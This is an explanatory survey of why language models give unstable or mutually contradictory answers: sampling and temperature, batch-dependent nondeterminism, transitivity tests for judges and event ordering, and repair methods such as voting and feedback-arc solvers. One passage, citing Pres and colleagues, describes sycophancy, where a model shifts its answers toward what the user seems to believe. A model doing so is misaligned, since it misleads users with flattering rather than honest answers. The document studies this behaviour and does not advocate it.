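# Logical inconsistency in language-model answers under repeated sampling, and methods for making a set of predictions consistent

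## Unstable answers, contradictory answers and wrong answers

Temporal relation extraction is the task of working out the order of the events in a text. A large language model can attempt it from a written request alone. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short news summaries and asked it to label each pair of events "before", "after", "equal" or "vague", where "vague" means the text leaves the order open. One of their prompts concerns Otto Warmbier, an American who died less than a week after returning from North Korea, and its pairs include his return and his detention there. Summaries in their own dataset have up to 18 events, so a single summary can require 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 labels.

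These labels depend on one another. If Warmbier's detention began before his return, and he returned before he died, then the detention must also have begun before the death, whatever label the model gives that pair. The model may give different labels when someone repeats the prompt, labels that contradict one another, or labels that are false. These failures need different measurements and different remedies, but people easily confuse them because all of them make a model look unreliable.

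### Runs and sets of predictions

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. As *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) describes, it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. A separate rule then picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete. Many systems pick partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. A *run* is one complete generation from a prompt.

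A set of related predictions is a group of answers whose truth or falsehood bears on one another, like the 153 labels above. Eirew and colleagues usually obtained the whole set from one run. The older practice was to ask about each pair separately, with at least one run per pair.

*Instability* means different answers to the same prompt in different runs. A *contradiction* is a set of answers that cannot all be true together, and it can occur within a single run or between runs on different prompts. An *error* is an answer that does not match the truth. In practice, the truth is usually a label chosen by human annotators, and these labels are imperfect. In *Beyond Pairwise*, one author relabelled 50 random pairs and matched the annotators' majority on 46.

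Someone who checks answers one at a time will miss most contradictions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the usual training methods miss them too, because they score each answer against its own input without considering how it fits with other answers. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answers towards whatever the user seems to believe. Each reply can seem fine on its own, so the inconsistency is visible only when someone compares two conversations.

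### Symmetry, transitivity and global consistency

Two rules reveal most contradictions between event labels. *Symmetry* requires a relation and its inverse to match, so if the storm came before the power cut, the power cut came after the storm. *Transitivity* requires relations to chain, so if the storm came before the power cut and the power cut came before the evacuation, the storm came before the evacuation. A set of predictions has *global consistency* when it contains no contradictions.

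Chained answers can also contradict each other on questions that don't involve time. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) repeats an example from Macaw, an older question-answering model, which answered "yes" when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but "no" when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

Some relations are not transitive, though, and even careful people make mistakes with them. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 short narratives and labelled every pair of events in each with one of 13 relations between time intervals. One of these is "meets", which holds when one event ends exactly as the next begins. If A meets B and B meets C, then A comes before C but does not meet it, because B lies between them. The human labels break this rule in 32 of the 360 narratives, so a model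 that gives the logically required answer there is marked wrong.

Random labels rarely satisfy transitivity when there are many events. With three events A, B and C, and only the labels "before" and "after", there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the three pairs. Three events have 3! = 6 possible orders, and each order corresponds to one set of labels. The other two sets are circular, for instance A before B, B before C and C before A, so random labels contradict one another a quarter of the time. With five events there are 1,024 sets and only 120 orders, and with 18 events fewer than one set in 10³⁰ is free of contradiction. Consistent labels across a long story therefore almost certainly reflect a single timeline, though not necessarily the real one.

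### How the failures come apart

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and three models each answer the same prompt three times. The last column counts correct labels among the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C.

| Behaviour | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but contradictory | A before B, B before C, C before A | the same | the same | 2 of 3 in every run |
| Unstable, with no contradiction in any run | order A, B, C | order B, A, C | order A, C, B | 3, 2 and 2 of 3 |
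| Stable, consistent and wrong | order C, B, A | the same | the same | 0 of 3 in every run |

The model that contradicts itself every time gets more labels right than the model with a coherent timeline. Contradiction is still evidence of error, because facts cannot conflict, so at least one label in the circle must be false. Instability is also evidence of error, because if a question has one right answer and two runs differ, at least one run is wrong. These inferences are appealing largely because they don't need an answer key. But answers that are stable and consistent may still all be false.

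Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured instability in models that judge which of two responses to a question is better. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the most frequent verdict. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely across questions. On about three questions in ten, a judge gave the same verdict every time, while on one question GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56% (the rate can exceed half because judges could also declare a tie). The response pairs were deliberately close in quality and their order varied at random, both of which raise the flip rate. Some of the flips may therefore come from the order of the responses rather than from chance in the generation.

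Stable errors are just as easy to find. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and compared their selections with those of a standard statistical program. In one task, the models had to choose 20 genes from a group near the threshold of significance. All three were equally repeatable, each making the same selection in all ten runs, but only Gemini's selection matched the reference exactly. The overlap with the reference, measured as shared genes divided by all genes on either list, was 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude.

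A model can also get a question wrong in most runs, often with the same wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that accept images on a path-following puzzle whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 41.7% to 74.3% of the time, depending on the model. Because there are so many possible sequences, independent errors would almost never match.

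The narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a model can be consistent without being correct. They asked about every pair in both directions, which let them test symmetry. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash violated symmetry in only 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both directions, compared with 37.6% for Qwen3.7-Flash, but 24.7% of the labels DeepSeek gave were wrong. They ran each model only once per narrative, so the experiment doesn't measure instability.

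A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. As an extreme case, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, imagine a model that consistently places every country at the North Pole. Pres and colleagues raise the more practical concern that a model learning to avoid contradiction may drift into answers too cautious to be informative. In event ordering, a model could avoid contradiction by labelling every pair of events "vague".

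### Scoring predictions against human labels

The usual score for event ordering guards against that trick. *Precision* is the share of the model's predictions that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the human labels that the model recovers. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which lies closer to the lower of the two. *An Improved Neural Baseline for Temporal Relation Extraction* (Ning, Subramanian and Roth, 2019) adapted these measures to event ordering by treating "vague" as no relation, so a correct "vague" earns no credit. Eirew and colleagues adopted this definition.

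Suppose human annotators give a definite order to ten pairs, and a model gives a definite order to eight pairs, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. A model that always answers "vague" recovers none of the ten, so its recall is zero.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is easier to inflate. In the data of Sakhawat and colleagues, "before" is the right label for 60.7% of the scored pairs, so a program that always answers "before" is 60.7% accurate. Its answers are also stable, and they never contradict each other because they place the events in the order they are listed. Sakhawat and colleagues mainly use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 13 relations. Always answering "before" gives a macro-F1 of 0.058, because the F1 score is zero for the other twelve relations.

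### The meanings of "self-consistency"

Much of the literature on these failures uses "self-consistency" to mean quite different things. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the name to a voting method that generates many lines of reasoning for one question and keeps the answer that most of them reach. They noted that their notion of consistency differed slightly from the one in earlier work on contradictions. Lin and colleagues use the word for freedom from contradiction, and Pres and colleagues use it for any required relation between a model's answers to related inputs.

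*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a study of turning written specifications into logical formulas, calls a model self-consistent to the extent that its repeated runs agree, measured as the share of pairs of runs that give equivalent formulas. If four runs out of five agree, 6 of the 10 pairs match and the score is 0.6, whereas Yagubyan's flip rate for the same five runs would be 0.2. Even figures that measure only instability therefore can't be compared without checking how each was calculated. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) defines consistency as using language similarly in similar settings or avoiding contradictions, which covers both instability and contradiction.

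From here on, "majority voting" means taking the most frequent answer over several runs, "instability" means disagreement between runs of the same prompt, and "global consistency" means that a whole set of predictions contains no contradictions. "Self-consistency" appears only where a paper uses it as the name of its own method.

### Two remedies

Majority voting addresses instability by running the same prompt several times and keeping the most frequent answer to each question. To address contradictions, a program called a solver searches all the sets of answers that obey rules such as symmetry and transitivity, and finds the one that the model's own answers support best.

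Of the three models in the table, voting corrects only the unstable one. "Before" wins the vote on every pair, which gives the true order A, B, C, although voting pair by pair is not guaranteed to produce a possible order. The other two models give the same answers in every run, so voting doesn't change them.

A solver leaves the timeline C, B, A unchanged because it breaks no rule. It will repair the circle, but it can do so by changing any one of the three labels, and when the runs are unanimous, the model's answers support all three repairs equally. One repair gives the true order. Each of the other two gives a coherent timeline with one correct label out of three, whereas the contradictory answers had two. Choosing a repair at random would lower the expected accuracy from 67% to 56%. To do better, the solver needs some sign of which label is most likely to be wrong, and disagreement between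 runs may provide one. Both remedies should therefore be judged by whether they make a model's predictions more accurate, not just more consistent.

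## Why the same prompt gives different answers

To pick a token, a language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The *softmax* function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more lopsided when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the final choice as a lookup. The software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number.

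Suppose a model chooses between the labels "before", with a score of 2.0, and "after", with a score of 1.6. Each label is a single token, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature T, the probability of "before" then depends only on the gap between the scores, which is 0.4, and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 / T)).

| Temperature | Probability of "before" | Probability of "after" | Chance that two runs disagree |
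|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4% |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 barely helps when the scores are this close. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually handles that setting by taking the highest-scoring token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*.

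### How one early token changes the label

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. Since each token depends on the ones before it, a small difference near the start can change everything that follows.

Suppose a model's explanation can open with one of three words. The first has probability 0.4, and explanations that start with it end in the label "after" 90% of the time. The other two have probability 0.3 each, and explanations that start with either of them end in "before" 90% of the time. The overall probability of "before" is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, so two runs disagree about 49% of the time. If the label's probability depends only on the opening word, the model will give one label or the other a probability of 0.9 when it reaches the answer, so its confidence at that point is a poor measure of how stable the answer is across runs.

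Greedy decoding takes the first opening, because its probability of 0.4 is the highest of the three, and then writes "after". It therefore gives the less common answer every time.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Although greedy decoding involves no random draw, it often produces different text across runs because the model's token scores can shift slightly.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and gets 1,000 again when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model's scores come from a very large number of such sums, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can affect which one scores higher.

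Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, attribute it to how graphics processors (GPUs) schedule parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejects this as the main explanation in its 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results match to the last bit, and text generation normally avoids operations whose results depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

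The article attributes the differences to batching instead. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its low-level arithmetic routines, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. Kernels are *batch-invariant* if a request gets the same result whatever the size of the batch.

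Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

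This is strong evidence about the cause, but it comes from a single prompt and counts distinct texts rather than distinct answers. Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between the texts didn't change the facts. The evidence also doesn't show that every change in batch size affects the output. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a smaller Qwen model, batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as running the prompt alone, but a batch of eight gave a text that diverged at token 58.

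Batch-invariant kernels are slower than standard ones. In a Thinking Machines Lab test, 1,000 short requests on one GPU took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of the lab's two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving system, adopted the same approach.

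Answers can still vary after the effects of batching are removed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels can give different results on different types of GPU. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so that batches could not vary, and still found differences when the server reused stored work from the start of an earlier prompt. People who use a model over the internet usually cannot control these conditions. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, report that hosted services do not guarantee deterministic output, and they quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

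### How much the numerical effects matter

Yuan and colleagues tested how much rounding alone can change a benchmark score. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings. These runs used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

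Nine points on this test is fewer than three problems, and the same model varied by only about one point on another mathematics test with 500 problems. Output length matters as well as test size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, varied by 1.7 points on AIME'24. A long explanation has more places where two tokens are nearly tied, and more text in which an early difference can grow. At one such place, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

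Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly. They ran four models on four types of GPU, with general-knowledge questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 prompts, and repeated each configuration 50 times. They compared the runs only up to the first token at which any of them diverged, so that every probability was based on the same preceding text. Probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar for all the models and GPUs, and the variation grew with batch size.

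Fu and colleagues found that token scores varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities, and the same change in score moves a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. With two possible labels and a temperature of 1, a small change in the gap between their scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If the gap changes by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.1 percentage points.

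Small changes in probability can alter the output of greedy decoding only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. A token at 0.7 with a rival at 0.3 is in the middle range, but it will stay ahead after a change of a few percentage points. Fu and colleagues argue that these changes also matter at higher temperatures. For a single label that seems doubtful, because moving a probability from 0.60 to 0.62 only lowers the chance that two sampled runs disagree from 48% to 47%. When the temperature is well above zero, most of the instability in a close decision comes from the random draw.

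### How often sampled answers change

Multiple-choice tests make this instability easy to measure, since no one has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each model every question in two such tests ten times, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model made the same choice at least nine times. This standard is strict, since a model that prefers one of two answers by 60% to 40% would meet it about 5% of the time.

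On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, nine small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered an average of 69% of questions consistently at temperature 0.3. The figure fell to 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. Three larger models answered 96% to 99% consistently at their best temperatures. The researchers warn that the larger models may have been trained on more of the test questions, which could account for some of the difference.

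A benchmark score can be highly repeatable even when many of the individual answers are not. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 62% of the questions consistently, but its accuracy averaged 63.4% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the ten repetitions. The accuracy stayed stable because the questions the model newly got right in one repetition roughly cancelled out those it newly got wrong.

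### Whether determinism solves the problem

Engineers need repeatable output to know that a new answer comes from their edit to a prompt, and auditors may need it to reproduce a decision exactly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues strongly against making deterministic output the default, but accepts its value for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

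Joshi and colleagues would rather keep the frequencies of different answers stable than force every answer to be identical. They argue that a model represents a distribution of possible answers, and that a single fixed answer hides both its uncertainty and its rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous reply 1% of the time, a tester who samples 300 replies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, whereas 300 deterministic runs all produce the same reply. This matters less if the finished system will also run deterministically, because its users won't see the sampled replies either, though a slightly different wording of the prompt may still bring out the failure.

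Making the output deterministic also doesn't make it correct. When the output is a single label, greedy decoding picks the more probable one. When the model reasons before answering, greedy decoding can produce the answer that sampling would give less often, as in the example with three openings. Pinhanez and colleagues didn't test temperature zero, but they did lower the temperature of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 1.0 to 0.3 on MMLU-Redux. The share of questions it answered consistently and correctly rose from 43% to 58%, while the share it answered consistently and wrongly rose from 7% to 22%. Half of the added consistency was in wrong answers, and average accuracy improved by only three points.

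Setting the temperature to zero can also increase the variance of expected scores across questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true-or-false test in which the model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Those chances have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. Half the scores are then 1 and half are 0, so the variance is 1/4. Miller concludes that removing the randomness triples the minimum variance.

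The arithmetic is correct, but temperature zero is no worse here than a single sampled run. Running each question once at temperature 1 adds random noise with an average variance of 1/6, which brings the total variance to 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, the same as at temperature zero. Sampling has an advantage only when the tester averages several runs or reads the probabilities directly. Four runs per question cut the noise to 1/24 and the total to 1/8. Repeating the test at temperature zero leaves the total at 1/4. For a test of 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points at temperature zero and about 3.5 with four sampled runs, and more runs can reduce it to about 2.9.

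This variance also depends on treating the questions as a sample from a larger pool. Someone who only wants the same score on the same 100 questions is better off with deterministic runs. But temperature zero can change the score. In Miller's second example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, and temperature zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The higher score is fair only if the aim is to measure the model at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs when there is enough computing power, and using 32-bit numbers for a single greedy run.

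Making a model's answers repeatable does not remove contradictions between its answers to different questions, and can even make them more common. Suppose a model labels three pairs of events in separate prompts, and gives a probability of 0.6 to each of "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A". If it samples the labels independently, they contradict each other when it picks all three of these or their three opposites, which happens with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely label, so the model contradicts itself in every run.

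## How often a model's answers contradict one another

Researchers count contradictions separately from instability, and the figure they get depends heavily on what they count.

To test symmetry, researchers ask about each pair in both directions and count the pairs whose two answers disagree. To test transitivity, they can draw each answer as an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, so that a contradiction appears as a cycle, a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. They can then count the triples that form a cycle, the larger groups that contain one, or the events that lie on one. They can also find the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every cycle.

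Suppose a model orders 20 events and labels all 190 pairs correctly except one: it says that the last event came before the first.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that must change | 1 of 190 | 0.5% |
| Triples that form a cycle | 18 of 1,140 | 1.6% |
| Groups of five events that contain a cycle | 816 of 15,504 | 5.3% |
| Events that lie on a cycle | 20 of 20 | 100% |

All four figures measure the same error. If the model had instead reversed the seventh and eighth events, every figure would be zero, because swapping two adjacent events still gives a possible order.

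In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four models compared texts on qualities such as coherence and fluency. Transitivity violations were rare overall, at 0.8% to 4.1% depending on the model and the quality, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one.

### The fewest answers that must change

Finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles is called the *minimum feedback arc set* problem ("arc" is another word for arrow). It is equivalent to finding the order of events with the fewest arrows pointing backwards. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

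Twenty events have 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A method that builds the order from subsets has to consider only 2²⁰ of them, about a million, so an exact answer is practical at this size. With 51 items, the same method would have to consider more than 2 × 10¹⁵ subsets. Studies therefore tend to use approximations, which quickly find a good order but not necessarily the best one. The number of backward arrows in any such order is an upper bound on the minimum.

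### Dates, maps and family trees

Lin and colleagues used an approximation of this kind to test 12 models on questions with definite answers. In the time tasks, they asked which of two artworks came out first, or which of two people was born first, using 20 artworks, 20 older historical figures and 20 recent ones. In the map tasks, they asked for the relative positions of 20 US cities and of 51 entries in a list of US states, and scored east–west and north–south separately. They asked about every pair in both directions, which makes 380 answers for a set of 20.

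To score a model, the researchers sorted the items by how many others the model had placed before each one, then counted the answers that contradicted this order. They divided that count by half the number of answers, so a score of 100% means that half the answers contradict the order. A model that always answers "before" scores 100%, because it contradicts itself on every pair. Random answers score somewhat lower, because the researchers derived the order from those same answers.

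| Model | Artworks | Older figures | Recent figures | States, east–west | States, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.68% | 9.50% | 1.05% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.21% | 13.68% | 1.07% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 14.74% | 14.74% | 3.68% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.16% | 57.14% | 62.96% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.94% | 25.93% | 27.03% | 88.2% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (16B) | 56.38% | 83.73% | 64.36% | 89.7% | 68.5% |

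On artworks, GPT-4o's score corresponds to 8 reversed answers out of 380, and o4-mini's to 28. DeepSeek-V2's 89.7% on the states corresponds to about 1,140 reversed answers out of 2,550, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen3-235B did far worse on the maps than GPT-4o and no better than some models a thirtieth of its size.

Familiarity probably matters more. The recent figures include Steve Jobs and Michael Jackson, while the older ones include Hugh Primas, a medieval Latin poet. GPT-4o's score was about 13 times as high on the older group. Lin and colleagues found that a model may give the same item different dates in different answers. They also found that some models favoured "before" over "after", some analysed the two items in the opposite order to the question and did not switch back, and some mishandled negative numbers.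 Longitudes in the US are negative, which helps explain why Llama-3-8B scored much worse on east–west than on north–south.

Models also need to combine facts that the prompt supplies. On a fictional map of 20 places, GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0% when the prompt listed every place's coordinates, but about 72% when it described each place only relative to the previous one. With the relative descriptions, o4-mini scored 0% for east–west and 3.15% for north–south. In the kinship task, the prompt gave ten relationships among 11 people and asked for the rest. DeepSeek-R1's answers made the same person a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another. The supplied facts determine every answer in this task, so its score is an error rate. It was 1.96% for o4-mini, 13.73% for GPT-4o and 84.31% for DeepSeek-V2.

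Training models on the underlying facts did not make their answers consistent. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the correct dates, its factual accuracy on artworks rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency score fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Qwen2-7B became both more accurate and more inconsistent on every dataset.

### Recovering a single order

Lin and colleagues tried two ways to repair the answers. One, the graph method, finds groups of items connected by cycles, sorts the items within each group, and reverses any arrows that go against the sorted order.

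The energy-based method starts with a consistent order and adjusts it to fit the answers. It gives each item i a position xᵢ on a line, and charges each answer "i is before j" a penalty of

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ).

The penalty is zero if j lies at least one unit after i, and grows as j moves closer to i or further before it. The program then shifts the positions step by step to reduce the total penalty.

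When the answers form a circle, with A before B, B before C and C before A, the total is at least 3. It equals 3 when the items are at positions 0, 1 and 2 in the order ABC, BCA or CAB, and also when all three share one position. The method therefore cannot identify which answer is wrong unless answers about other items break the tie.

To test the energy-based method, the researchers generated answers from the true positions of the US states, reversed a random share of them, and tried to recover the original order. The recovered order was nearly correct when few answers were reversed, and its error grew roughly in proportion to the share reversed, up to about 30%. Real errors are harder to repair than these random ones. If a model consistently dates a poet a century too late, its answers agree with one another, so neither method would correct his position.

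The quality of the repaired map depends on the original answers. GPT-4o's answers gave a recognisable map of the United States, while Qwen2-7B's gave a nearly random scatter. Correcting GPT-4o's map completely required only 14 true east–west answers and 22 true north–south answers from outside the model, out of 1,275 pairs in each direction.

### Whether models can spot a contradiction

A model could in principle catch its own contradictions. Lin and colleagues tested ten models on sets of map directions that could not all be true, and told the models to point out any inconsistency. GPT-4o did so in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

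*LogiConBench* is a benchmark of automatically generated logic problems, each with two to five statements built from words such as "and", "or" and "not". Given a true or false label for each statement, the best of 14 models correctly judged 85% to 95% of the time whether the labels contradicted one another. When models had to list every combination of labels that is free of contradiction, the best one, GPT-5, gave a complete and correct list only 34% of the time on average. Without examples in the prompt, its success rate fell from 38% with two statements to 7% with five, where there are 32 combinations to check.

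This benchmark is useful because the same models already score above 95% on older tests of logical consistency. But it mostly measures how well models reason about statements they are given, not whether their own answers agree with one another.

### Consistency in comparisons

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured three properties in ten models that compared items in pairs. *Transitivity* is the share of randomly drawn five-item groups, up to 1,000 of them, in which the model's choices form no cycle. Random answers would score about 12%. *Commutativity* is the share of pairs for which a model picks the same item after the two swap places in the prompt. *Negation invariance* is the share for which the model correctly reverses its answer when the question is reversed, for example from "which summary is better?" to "which is worse?".

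One of the three tasks was to put events from short stories in order. On this task, the larger hosted version of DeepSeek-V2 scored 93.8% for transitivity, 91.9% for commutativity and 91.1% for negation invariance. Llama-2-7B scored 88.4%, 56.0% and 49.7%. Phi-3-mini had the highest transitivity, at 97.2%, but when the models answered directly, it agreed with the human order on only 60.2% of pairs, the lowest share of any model.

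A high transitivity score can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues built each set of arrows by asking about each pair once, with the two items in list order. A model that always picked the first item would score 100% for transitivity and zero for commutativity. A weaker preference for the first item may explain part of Llama-2-7B's 88.4% transitivity score.

Newer models can be just as uneven in how well they follow different consistency rules. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but 29.2% of its forecasts moved the wrong way in a test of whether probabilities respond steadily to an increasing "dose".

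Asking models to reason before answering generally made their comparisons less transitive. On the story events, transitivity fell from 93.8% to 81.6% for DeepSeek-V2 and from 88.4% to 40.5% for Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply different standards when it reasons about different pairs.

They then tested whether cleaner training data would help. They took human comparisons of summaries, flipped 10% of the labels at random to simulate noise, and ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. They used this ranking to generate a new set of comparisons with no contradictions, then trained Llama-3-8B on that set.

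| Training data | Agreement with humans | Transitivity | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Cleaned comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Cleaned, plus reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on the noisy data improved both accuracy and transitivity. Cleaning the data made the model more consistent but no more accurate. The cleaned set was twice as large as the noisy one, so the extra data may explain part of the gain in consistency. Negation invariance improved only when the training data included reversed questions.

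### Circular verdicts from model judges

Developers often use one model to judge the answers of others, but if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, there is no winner. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both at temperature zero, compare pairs of answers to a varied set of instructions. They showed each pair in both orders, called the judge twice for each order, and averaged the results.

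GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were circular for 3.98% of the instructions when the three competing models differed clearly in ability, and for 8.45% when the models were close in ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every case, a little below the 25% expected from random verdicts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found a similar range for judges of long answers: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) surveys earlier work and also concludes that weaker judges are less transitive.

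The order of the answers explains much of this, but not all of it. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of the instructions had at least one verdict that depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts depended much less on order, and averaging over both orders cut its circular verdicts by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random. Some circular verdicts remained even among instructions where all three of its verdicts were the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that the verdicts may depend on different qualities in different comparisons, as when one answer wins on accuracy and another on style.

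These cycles affect rankings that compare every model with one fixed baseline model. When Xu and colleagues changed the baseline, an average of only 61% of the 20 models kept their rank. Yet *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency totals often matter least for recovering a ranking. If two answers are almost equally good, putting them in the wrong order does little harm.

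Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to remove circular verdicts from a judge's training data. They report that 67.96% of the answers judged by Qwen2.5-Max were involved in non-transitive verdicts, far above the rates that Xu and colleagues found. Much of the gap comes from the measure, which counts every answer in a group connected by cycles, as the last row of the table of 20 events does. It also treats a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two answers swap positions, and it draws each tie as arrows in both directions. If A beats B but the judge ties both with C, all three answers count as non-transitive, even though there is no cycle of outright wins.

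Yu and colleagues sorted each connected group by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with that order, about 20% of the data. Qwen2.5-7B trained on the remaining verdicts had an average non-transitivity of 50.50%, compared with 64.28% when trained on the full data. Discarding a random 20% instead made little difference. Agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

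*Voting with the Graph* (2025), which describes a related method, assumes that cycles come mainly from random error and warns that filtering may discard valid preferences when this assumption is wrong.

### Which contradictions are noise

Random error alone can produce many cycles. Suppose a model's most likely answers follow the order A, B, C, but each answer comes out reversed with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the A–C answer is reversed, or if the other two are reversed and A–C is not. The total probability is

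e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

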